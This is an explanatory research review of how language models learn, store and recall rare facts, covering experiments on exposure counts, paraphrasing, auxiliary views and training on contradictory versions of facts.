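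These figures don't translate directly into a number of real facts. Allen-Zhu and Li drew almost every attribute independently, so a person's university doesn't help predict their employer. Real facts are often partly predictable from one another, and a predictable fact takes fewer bits to store. But a general-purpose model also has to use some of its weights for grammar, reasoning and everything else in its training text.

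### Facts that compete with other text

Zucchet and colleagues' model learned roughly half the attributes of the people who appeared less often in its training data after eleven exposures. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed millions of tokens per passage for a quarter of their questions to be answered correctly. The experiments differ in many ways, but one obvious difference is that Zucchet and colleagues trained their model only on biographies.

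Allen-Zhu and Li examined such competition by filling seven eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The remaining eighth still gave the useful facts 100 exposures each, but the model stored about 20 times less of this useful information than it did without the extra text. With more repetition, the shortfall relative to 100 exposures and no extra text shrank to threefold after 300 exposures and 1.3-fold after 1,000. When the extra text instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The amount of extra text therefore mattered less than how much unrepeated detail it contained.

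*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), mixes synthetic biographies with real web text. A model learned almost none of the biographies when their share of the mixture was below a critical threshold, but learned many when it was just above. Increasing model size with the mixture fixed produced a similar jump. Longer training below the threshold did not solve the problem, and accuracy could remain near zero even after about 3,000 exposures to each biography.

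Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity minimizes its total loss by using each bit of capacity where it reduces loss the most. Learning a biography reduces loss in proportion to the biography's frequency, f. If all biographies are equally frequent, learning each one reduces loss by the same amount. Web text offers diminishing returns because the model learns its most useful patterns first.

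A simplified calculation shows that a slight increase in the biographies' frequency, f, can change the best allocation of capacity from learning none of them to learning all of them. Suppose that the avoidable loss on web text is proportional to m^−0.3, where m is the capacity used for it. One more bit of capacity then reduces that loss by an amount proportional to m^−1.3. A model with total capacity M should therefore use none of it for biographies until f exceeds a threshold proportional to M^−1.3. If all the biographies together need 5% of its capacity, the model should learn every one of them once f reaches the same constant times (0.95M)^−1.3, which is only 7% above the threshold.

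In the same calculation, doubling the capacity lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.5. Gu and colleagues likewise found that larger models have lower thresholds. A small model can also benefit from a smaller set of facts. If a random subset of the biographies replaces the full set and takes up the same share of the text, each biography appears more often and can cross the threshold.

The threshold Chang and colleagues proposed arises because a model forgets a fact between exposures, so closer spacing would help. In the knapsack account, the threshold arises because other text is a better use of the model's capacity, so the model leaves the fact out however long training lasts. Allen-Zhu and Li's results fit a strict threshold less well, since extra exposures steadily recovered the lost knowledge. But the competing text in their experiment consisted of random details that the model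 had little chance to learn, so it took up less capacity than learnable text would.

The knapsack logic implies that a model trained on conflicting versions of a fact might also leave out a rarely stated one, but none of these experiments included conflicting versions.

### Recognising a fact without producing it

A model that cannot produce a fact may still have learned something about it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared a model's ability to answer a question with its ability to judge a proposed answer, and called the difference the generation-verification gap. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on the sentences alone. In the recognition test, a model had to accept the correct answer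 and reject a false one, so always saying yes would score 50%.

In every model, recognition developed before production. For a period, each model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. This gap usually closed with further exposures, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end of training. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

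Part of this gap arises because recognizing a fact is easier than generating it. Suppose training raises the probability of a person's true birthplace from 1 in 800 to 1 in 100, while another city has a probability of 2 in 100. Greedy decoding would produce the wrong city, but in a comparison the model would still pick the true one over almost any other. Success at recognition therefore shows that the exposures changed the model's predictions, but not that the model stores a complete answer that it fails to produce.

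Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in commercial models, using real facts that probably differ in how much text covers them. For basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time. Given one correct and one false score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the false one in about 2%, and both in about 10%. The result was much weaker for winning lottery numbers, which receive little lasting coverage, and production was less accurate than recognition for every year. A fact can therefore be too rare for a model to produce but common enough for it to recognise, though recognition also needs some minimum exposure.

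These invented facts were added to models that had already finished pretraining, so the experiment does not directly show what happens to rare facts encountered during pretraining. Evidence from released models suggests that many rare facts are stored in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage of the article, either alone or followed by a question. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer separate questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions.

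Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of articles and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. The gap in recall was much larger. Without intermediate reasoning, the model could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited articles and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rarer facts and 11 for the popular ones.

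Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether, as the capacity experiments predict. Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts in its version with one billion weights, and 23% in its version with 27 billion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also relates recall in real models to model size and topic frequency. However, page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. A fact from a seldom-visited Wikipedia article may still have appeared far more often than facts about the rarest people in a synthetic population.

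## Changing the wording while the fact stays the same

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored many rare facts that it could not recall. One possible reason is that its training text stated those facts in only a few wordings. Researchers can test this by varying the wording of the training text while keeping the facts the same.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the facts always in that order, and the model trained on each biography about 540 times.

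They then finetuned the model, or trained it further on a narrower task, to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The finetuning questions covered half of the people, and the test questions covered the rest. The model could therefore learn what a question looks like from finetuning, but it had to get the test answers from the biographies.

After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model, with 682 million weights and 1,350 passes over the biographies, also failed. Changing the biographies worked much better:

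| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five biographies, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

The training settings stayed the same, which implies that a person with five biographies had about as many total exposures as a person with one. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them.

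### Why a memorised fact can be out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model and trained a simple linear classifier to read each attribute from its internal state at several points in a biography. If the model links an employer to a name, the classifier should identify the employer soon after the name appears. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier almost always identified the employer before any of the attributes had appeared.

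The first model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the attributes before it. This works well in training because the birth date and city alone identify almost everyone, with 13.4 million possible combinations for 100,000 people. But a question gives only the name. The model did best on birth dates (33%), which came directly after the name in every biography. Reordering the attributes removes the shortcut because the ones before the employer change from one copy to the next, while the name always comes first.

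Results from a second classifier, which was given the model's internal state after the model had processed only the name, support this account. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across versions of the training text.

Finetuning after pretraining could not fix the problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though the text had only one biography per person. It learned from the questions first and only later connected the biographies to them.

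### Well-described people help the others

Because most real people don't have five biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, with five reworded and reordered biographies each. The original people had only one each, and they finetuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people still rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a LLaMA model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

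The text about the original people had not changed, so adding the celebrities' biographies must have affected how the model stored it. The classifiers again showed that the attributes were linked more directly to the names. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, which suggests that the extra text has to resemble the biographies. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, text about people who appeared often helped the model learn about people who appeared less often in a similar way.

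This result limits what we can conclude from the 9.7% figure. A commercial model's training data includes many well-described people, so the model can probably retrieve some facts that appear there in only one wording.

### When variety slows learning

The biography experiments don't settle how much variety is best. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) study this question in *Facts in Stats*, using an artificial language small enough that they could train a four-layer model under many conditions.

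Each training sequence has 50 tokens and combines two streams. The statistical stream stands in for ordinary language and consists of filler tokens, each drawn with probabilities that depend on the one before. The factual stream supplies a source token and its target, like a person and a birthplace. A template sets the filler's probabilities and the two positions where the pair goes. The experimenters varied how many of the ten templates each of the 100 pairs appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping the pair's total number of appearances roughly constant.

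In the recall test, the model received the first half of a sequence, including the source token, and generated the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the right target and no other fact token. The model always eventually reached perfect accuracy on combinations of pair and template from the training data, but it took longer when each pair appeared in more templates.

On new combinations, however, a model that had seen each pair in only one or two templates failed if the templates put the pairs in different positions, and more training did not help. If every template used the same positions, low variety caused only a slight delay, because the model could use position alone to determine where the target belonged.

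The best amount of variety also depended on the length of training. After about 3,000 steps, pairs that appeared in an intermediate number of templates did best. By 16,000 steps, the most varied pairs had caught up, while the least varied had improved little. A short experiment could therefore make variety look harmful even if it would prove necessary in a longer one.

Behnia and colleagues traced the slowdown to the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities. When they copied this layer from a well-trained model and froze it, high variety no longer slowed learning. The failure at low variety involved more than the output layer, since retraining only that layer on varied data barely improved recall, much as finetuning had failed to help with the single biographies. These models use only three filler tokens, so the exact thresholds are weak evidence about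 natural language.

### Knowing which words go together

A model may be unable to use a fact even after training on ten wordings of it. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) finetuned existing models on invented facts about countries, their capitals and the animals those capitals are famous for. One set of training texts stated each fact directly in ten ways, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."

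The other set referred to the facts without stating them. With real names, a passage would read that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. The colours change from passage to passage, and Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does. To predict "green", the model has to link France to Paris on its own.

After training on the direct statements, LLaMA 3 8B gave the right capital a far higher probability than another city, with a log ratio of 13.6. But it gave that capital almost exactly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" (a log ratio of 0.003). Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned co-occurrence, meaning which words tend to appear together. After training on the indirect references, the two log ratios were 2.1 and 3.4. The models also differed in how well they could use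 the facts:

| Test of LLaMA 3 8B | Direct statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question in the reverse direction | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Question combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Passages with and without indirect references both led to about 98% accuracy on simple questions, but the indirect references raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 61.3% to 74.6%. Part of this gain may come from practice, since the indirect passages require the same kind of two-step lookup as the hardest questions. The benefit was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia.

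Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct statements teach so little because co-occurrence is easy to learn and soon brings the loss to its minimum, leaving no prediction error to drive further learning. To test this, they reset the upper two thirds of the network's layers to their original weights, which removed much of the co-occurrence knowledge, and trained on the same statements again. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% without any new text.

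O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, are more optimistic about rewording. One of their invented facts is that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen may repeat this rule without concluding that the vessel would melt. They measured the gap between the share of responses that contained the fact and the share that answered the question.

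The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points when the model had trained on one statement in two fixed formats, but only 3 to 4 points after it trained on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the model's ability to apply the fact. Varied prompts narrowed the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points even when all 24 only asked for the fact or restated it.

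This result is hard to reconcile with the ten direct statements that taught mostly co-occurrence. The form of the examples may explain the difference, because O'Neill and colleagues trained their models to respond to prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used plain statements. Both teams finetuned already pretrained models on small sets of facts, so neither result shows how much a fact's wording must vary during pretraining for a model to learn it.

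### Explaining a document instead of rewording it

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways of varying a text that earlier experiments often mixed. A paraphrase follows the original text but changes the wording. An "auxiliary view" presents the same material in another form, such as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a series of questions and answers.

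The researchers used 36 real documents that were not in OLMo 2's training data: twelve each of computer science papers, US appeals court opinions and medical case reports. Language models wrote the paraphrases and auxiliary views. Factual probes came almost word for word from sentences in the originals, which should favour training on the originals. Inference probes tested conclusions that follow from the documents but are not stated in them.

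Lee and colleagues gave every condition the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding auxiliary views left less room for the originals and paraphrases. In the version closest to real pretraining, they resumed a 7B model from a checkpoint with its optimiser state and original data, and added the documents to 100 consecutive batches:

| Text about the documents | Log probability of the exact factual answer | Factual questions, multiple choice | Inference questions, multiple choice |
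|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Moving tokens from paraphrases to auxiliary views improved all the measures, including the probability of the original's exact phrase. Training on auxiliary views alone raised multiple-choice accuracy further, but made that phrase less probable than training on repeated originals did. The finding that explanations improve near-verbatim recall therefore holds on both measures only if the model also trains on the original text.

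The exact answer phrases appeared less often in the auxiliary views (0.11 times per thousand tokens) than in the paraphrases (0.22) or the originals (0.39). Two thirds of the phrases never appeared in the auxiliary views.

The benefit also did not depend on using a model with much knowledge of the subjects to write the text. Lee and colleagues generated auxiliary views with eleven combinations of model and settings. Peak factual accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 40.5% across these combinations, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The model with the least knowledge of the subjects, gpt-oss-20B, produced the most useful text.

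The effect on factual questions is modest, however, and it shrinks when the extra copies of the originals and paraphrases are removed. Those copies had been added to match token counts and could have caused overfitting. Without them, adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases raised factual accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.2%, a difference smaller than the sampling error of each figure (about 0.7 points with 4,515 questions). Auxiliary views alone reached 39.9%, and their lead on inference questions was larger (46.5% against 41.5%), although there were only 322 of those.

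The model with 1 billion weights gained little from auxiliary views, while the advantage grew from 7 billion to 32 billion weights. Five other models with 7 to 12 billion weights all answered more questions correctly when their training text included auxiliary views. Lee and colleagues got similar results with explanations written by people, but they tested these on only two documents.

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ranking with 265 articles and short books. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly before extra training and 38.2% after continued pretraining on the texts themselves. Paraphrases helped, but each additional batch added little.

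Their alternative, EntiGraph, extracts the people, objects and concepts in a text and has a language model describe how pairs and triples of them are related. Accuracy kept rising with more of this generated text, reaching 56.2% at 455 million tokens. The paraphrase set had only 38 million tokens, so comparing the final scores is unfair, but Yang and colleagues already saw a clear gap between the two methods at that size.

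"Synthetic continued pretraining" suggests that EntiGraph rearranges knowledge so that it is easier to learn. If a book relates A to B in one chapter and B to C in another, a paraphrase repeats those two links, while a passage about A and C states a third that the book only implies. This makes EntiGraph a less pure test of wording, because some of its sentences state relations that the source never states directly.

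### When paraphrase beats repetition

Allen-Zhu and Li found a very large benefit from varied biographies, but in OLMo, identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases. Lee and colleagues attribute this disagreement to batch size. In a separate experiment with six documents and batches of 64 sequences, their 7B model improved for about 20 exposures to the originals, then deteriorated sharply. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it improved for about 40 exposures.

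Larger batches contained more general text, which seems to have prevented the same deterioration. At 256 sequences, repeating the originals worked almost as well as paraphrasing on inference probes and slightly better on factual probes for the 7B and 13B models. At 1,024 sequences, paraphrasing had no consistent advantage. Allen-Zhu and Li used much smaller batches (96 sequences) than Chang and colleagues (2,048).

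Batch size is probably only part of the explanation. Chang and colleagues stopped after ten exposures, before repetition began to do harm even in the small batches that Lee and colleagues used. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their single biographies about 540 times, with no general text mixed in, and the biographies' fixed order gave the model a shortcut. They also tested the model by having it answer questions, while Chang and colleagues measured changes in log probability. Any of these differences could make varied wording look more or less valuable.

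A comparison at much larger scale comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), in which the Kimi Team describes a model with about a trillion weights. The team took an early checkpoint, continued training on knowledge-rich text and measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
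| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Each condition presents the content ten times, so the 5.2-point gain supports rewriting over repetition. But 3.6 of those points come from replacing the original with a single rewritten version, also shown ten times, which adds no variety within the experiment. The rewritten text may have been easier to learn from, or it may have complemented original text that the checkpoint had already seen. Only the remaining 1.6 points come from a clear comparison of ten wordings with one.

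The Kimi Team's rewriting prompts also asked for different styles and perspectives, so some versions may have been closer to auxiliary views than to paraphrases. For the final model, the team rewrote each large collection of knowledge text at most twice.

### What counts as a new exposure

Counting exposures gives equal weight to every text that states a fact. In the biographies, about 540 exposures per person produced either 9.7% or 96.6% accuracy, depending on how the texts differed. Which unit is useful for counting exposures depends on what the model later has to do.

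Another copy of the same string helps a model reproduce a passage, at least until the model overfits. Restating a fact helps the model answer questions in new words most when the restatement removes a pattern that the model could use instead of the fact. This is why reordering the biographies did more than replacing their phrases. The most valuable text for teaching a model to reason with a fact is often text in which the model needs that fact to predict something else. Such text may not contain the original answer phrase.

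The distinction also matters for contradictory facts. If the seven Lyon texts in the earlier example were copies of one press release and the three Turin texts were independent articles, the Turin texts may have more influence than their number suggests when a question's wording matches neither the press release nor the articles. These experiments cannot show whether this happens, because all their rewritten texts were meant to agree.

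## Mixing contradictory answers in one training set

When contradictory versions of a fact are mixed together in a training set and nothing distinguishes them, training loss is lowest if the model matches their frequencies, giving each version a probability equal to its share of the statements. Researchers have tested how closely trained models follow this prediction, and whether a true version has an advantage over a false one.

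### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov ran the most detailed of these tests, with more than 500 training runs on generated mathematics problems. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15.

The incorrect solutions contain either random or coherent errors. A random error changes a step arbitrarily, so the answer might be 2x + 11. A coherent error applies the same false rule to every problem of the same type. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c always gives 2x + 5 for this problem.

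The comparison tested whether training favours whatever is easiest to compress. Correct mathematics follows a few rules that cover every problem, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A coherent false rule is about as compact as the true one, so it should not have the same disadvantage. Krestnikov trained GPT-2-style models with 3.5 to 86 million weights from scratch, and later repeated the main comparison with models of up to 3.08 billion weights.

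### Why pairwise tests favour the truth

Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one incorrect solution. This test favours the correct answer whenever the errors can take several forms.

Suppose half of the training solutions are correct and the other half are spread evenly over N false answers. If a model matches these frequencies and hasn't memorised which error went with which problem, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.5/N. If N is 10, each false answer gets 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any false one, so pair accuracy is 100%, even though the model gives the correct answer no more probability than its share of the training solutions.

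Krestnikov therefore measures the correct share, which counts every false answer that the error-generating program could have produced:

correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ)]

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. Adding more false forms doesn't change it, so anything above 50% means the model favours the correct answer beyond its frequency.

The two measures give very different pictures of models trained with random errors:

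| Weights | Pair accuracy | Correct share | Correct share, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

In the second corpus, each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or incorrectly. Models with 86 million weights modestly prefer correct answers when trained on either corpus. On the main corpus, pair accuracy is about four times as far above 50% as the correct share is.

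A model that can't do the arithmetic spreads probability over many wrong answers, whatever it was trained on, so the very low shares of the smallest models do not mean that they prefer falsehoods. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no errors, where the correct share should be 100%. The largest model scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored 64.1%. A small preference for the truth could therefore go undetected in the smaller models.

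### Consistent errors keep their share

The models did not favor correct answers over coherent errors. Across the four model sizes, the correct share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, with the highest value at 86 million weights. Most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and multiplying fewer token probabilities tends to give a text a higher probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

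The difference between random and coherent errors also appears when a model writes out its own solutions. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-weight models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Some of this gap could arise because random errors split probability among many wrong answers. If a model assigns 45% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of eleven wrong ones, greedy decoding outputs the correct answer. If a single wrong answer has the remaining 55%, greedy decoding outputs that instead, and the model appears less accurate even though it assigns the correct answer the same probability.

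Consistent errors persist because the model can predict them. Krestnikov tested this with larger models of a newer design, using multiplication problems that never appeared in training. The false answer was the correct product plus an offset, and the corpora differed in how the program picked the offset. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, a pattern the model can learn. Other corpora used a sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or a calculation involving every number in the problem, which no model learned.

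| How the program chose the false answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 53.2–56.1% |
| From three digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| From two digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| No false answers in training | 96.4–99.0% |

The ranges cover models from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, but only the two smallest sizes were trained on the two-digit and three-digit versions. Frequency matching would give 50% to 51.3% in every row except the last. The correct answer gained probability when the model could not predict the false answer, but that advantage disappeared or reversed when it could.

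The one-digit result may mean that the model shifted towards the false system, or only that it became less sure of its arithmetic. Krestnikov could not separate these explanations, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities. In the model with 474 million weights, the correct answer held 43.4% of the probability and was still the most probable single answer. The false answer that the digit selects held roughly 24%, estimated from its comparison with the correct answer, and other false answers held the remaining 32% or so.

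Network design may also matter. With random errors, a GPT-2-style model with 413 million weights had a correct share of 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for the newer design at almost the same size.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

These controls do not support three claims from the first version of the work: that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size, that coherent errors push it below chance, and that it strengthens as the false system becomes more complicated to describe. The correct share contradicts the first claim, and the difference in length explains the result behind the second.

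Two experiments had seemed to support the third claim. In one, the program picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, pair accuracy rose by 32 percentage points, but the correct share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the other, a single false rule used a table of constants. As the table grew from one constant to 64, at 86 million weights, the correct answer's share against the one false answer used in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible false answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both experiments, the models had only become worse at guessing which false answer would appear. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the research, not as a mechanism the experiments have demonstrated.

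The false rule with only one constant is an exception to the finding that models do not filter out consistent errors. The correct share against this rule was above 50% at every model size, from 55.6% in the largest model to 63.0% in the model with 12 million weights. Nobody has yet explained why this rule differs from the coherent rules that kept their full share.

### When most of the answers are wrong

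An advantage of a few percentage points matters little if false statements greatly outnumber true ones. Krestnikov varied this by giving each problem one correct solution and one, two or four solutions with random errors. The results for 86 million weights, from two runs each, were as follows:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency matching | Correct share | Correct share, equal lengths |
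|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The share of correct answers fell as errors became more common, but it stayed above the frequency-matching value, and the gap did not shrink. Krestnikov cautiously interprets this as a preference that persists, but does not grow, as noise increases.

With four wrong solutions for each correct one in training, the model assigned 64% of the probability to false answers. But each problem had about eight possible false answers on average, so a typical one got only about 8%, compared with 36% for the correct answer. Greedy decoding could therefore still often give the right answer.

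Coherent errors don't have this weakness, because all the probability given to false answers falls on a single answer. In the smallest model, the false answer was more probable than the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, 85% when 70% were false, and 90% when 80% were false.

These are percentages of problems, so they can't be compared directly with the training proportions. If a model trained on 60% false solutions matched that frequency perfectly, it would give the false answer a probability of 0.6 on every problem, and the false answer would be the more probable one in 100% of the pairs. The observed 72% shows that the model's probabilities vary from problem to problem, but it doesn't show that the model exaggerates the majority.

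### Facts with no rule behind them

Correct solutions to different math problems follow the same rules, so a model can be more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one, even on a problem it has never seen. No such rules determine an invented person's birthplace, so learning where thousands of other people were born does not help a model work out whether this person comes from Lyon or Turin. The advantage that correct answers had over random errors may therefore not extend to arbitrary facts.

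Krestnikov tried to test this with Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing the people, places, dates and other entities in half of the training text. Coherent substitution always replaced a given entity with the same alternative. On 2,000 new paragraphs, the models ranked the original above the altered version in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% that frequency matching predicts. In ordinary prose too, therefore, the models favored consistent falsehoods about as often as those falsehoods' share of the training text would predict.

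With random substitution, pair accuracy was about 70%, but this is not evidence that the models preferred the truth. A typical paragraph had eight entities to replace, which allowed so many false versions that a model matching only training frequencies would favor the original in nearly every comparison. The correct share is also unreliable here, because even a paragraph with a single entity had about 2,760 possible replacements. An 86-million-weight model trained only on unaltered text gave the original 5.6% of the total probability in such paragraphs.

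The training data also did not include the tested paragraphs. These runs therefore show whether a model learns a false mapping between names, but not which of two versions of a fact it gives after training on both.

However, real facts are not completely arbitrary, because a false birthplace may conflict with a person's nationality or school. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of coherent-error problems against other areas of mathematics, pair accuracy rose from around 50% to between 60% and 71%. This suggests that links to other knowledge can expose a consistent error, but the size of the effect is uncertain without the correct share.

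### Changing the ratio of two versions

A more direct test is to take an arbitrary fact, write texts supporting two versions of it, and vary their proportions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, built a very large collection of such texts. They extracted facts from Wikidata, a public database, replaced the answer in each with another of the same type, and had a language model write supporting passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. In one example, Anne Hathaway's Emmy becomes a Hugo Award for a science fiction novel.

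They then continued the pretraining of three models on 1.06 billion tokens, mixing passages for the original and conflicting versions in different ratios. Afterwards they asked multiple-choice questions with four options: the original answer, the substituted one and two unrelated ones. The models chose the original answer this often:

| Original to conflicting passages | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen1.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
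|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 54.4% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| 2:1 | 36.5% | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| 1:1 | 34.2% | 65.4% | 31.7% |
| 2:3 | 32.7% | 61.0% | 29.8% |

These figures fit neither a simple majority rule nor a proportional decline. The models answered with their most probable option, so a model that had learned both answers and matched their frequencies should have kept choosing the original at 2:1 and switched to the conflicting answer at 2:3. Instead, the rates at which LLaMA3 and Mistral chose the original fell by 18 and 22 percentage points at 2:1, when it was still in the majority, and by much less after that. Between 2:1 and 2:3, the original's share of the passages fell from 67% to 40%, but LLaMA3's rate of choosing it fell by only four points.

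The drop in original answers may partly reflect fewer exposures to them, because every run used the same number of tokens and adding conflicting passages meant removing passages that stated the original. A run that replaced the conflicting passages with unrelated text would show how large this effect was. Even with no conflicting passages, LLaMA3 chose the original answer only 54% of the time, so it was far from having learned all the facts. The drop could also mean that the model chose the conflicting version more often, the unrelated options more often, or both.

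Some of the conflicting passages also did not contradict the real facts. Su and colleagues averaged over three kinds of conflict: misinformation, changes dated in the future, and facts about a different person with the same name. A model could consistently learn both that Hathaway has an Emmy and that she will win a Hugo in 2033. The real facts had also appeared in the models' earlier training, so the ratio in the new text was not the ratio across all their training data.

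Models trained on conflicting answers could still read an answer from a passage. When the question came with a passage supporting the original answer, they chose that answer in at least 93.8% of cases at every ratio. They had difficulty when answering from parametric knowledge, without a passage.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer to the two-version case. It pairs each true statement with one plausible false one and continues pretraining on texts about these pairs alone, varying the false share across values such as 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. It measures which of the two endings the model prefers after the same prompt. Because each fact has only one false ending, splitting can't inflate the score. But it also starts from a pretrained model, which may still favour the true version because of earlier exposure to it.

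### Learning from many fallible sources

A model can be more accurate than any of the people who wrote its training text when their errors differ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the moves in games from an online chess site, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the players' ratings or the rules.

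Two models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a very low sampling temperature, where the model almost always plays its most probable move. Low temperature is provably necessary in the paper's theoretical setting, because a model that exactly imitates a mixture of players has an expected score equal to the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's score.

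Low temperature removes this limit because it works like a vote. Suppose in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six poor moves, each 10% of the time. Sampling from the model at normal temperature produces the best move 40% of the time, while greedy decoding produces it every time. This works even if the training data comes from only one player, as long as the player's mistakes are random.

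*When Learners Surpass their Sources* (2014) describes a similar distinction in studies of people learning from an inconsistent speaker. Learners may reproduce the speaker's frequencies ("frequency matching") or use one form more often than the speaker does ("frequency boosting"). In a language model, training produces the matching, and low-temperature decoding then adds the boosting.

The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its training data, where moves in common positions varied less than in the datasets with lower rating limits. Better players may make fewer random mistakes and have more of their remaining mistakes in common. But the other two models also played no better than around 1500, so the results are also consistent with a limit on how well models of this size can play.

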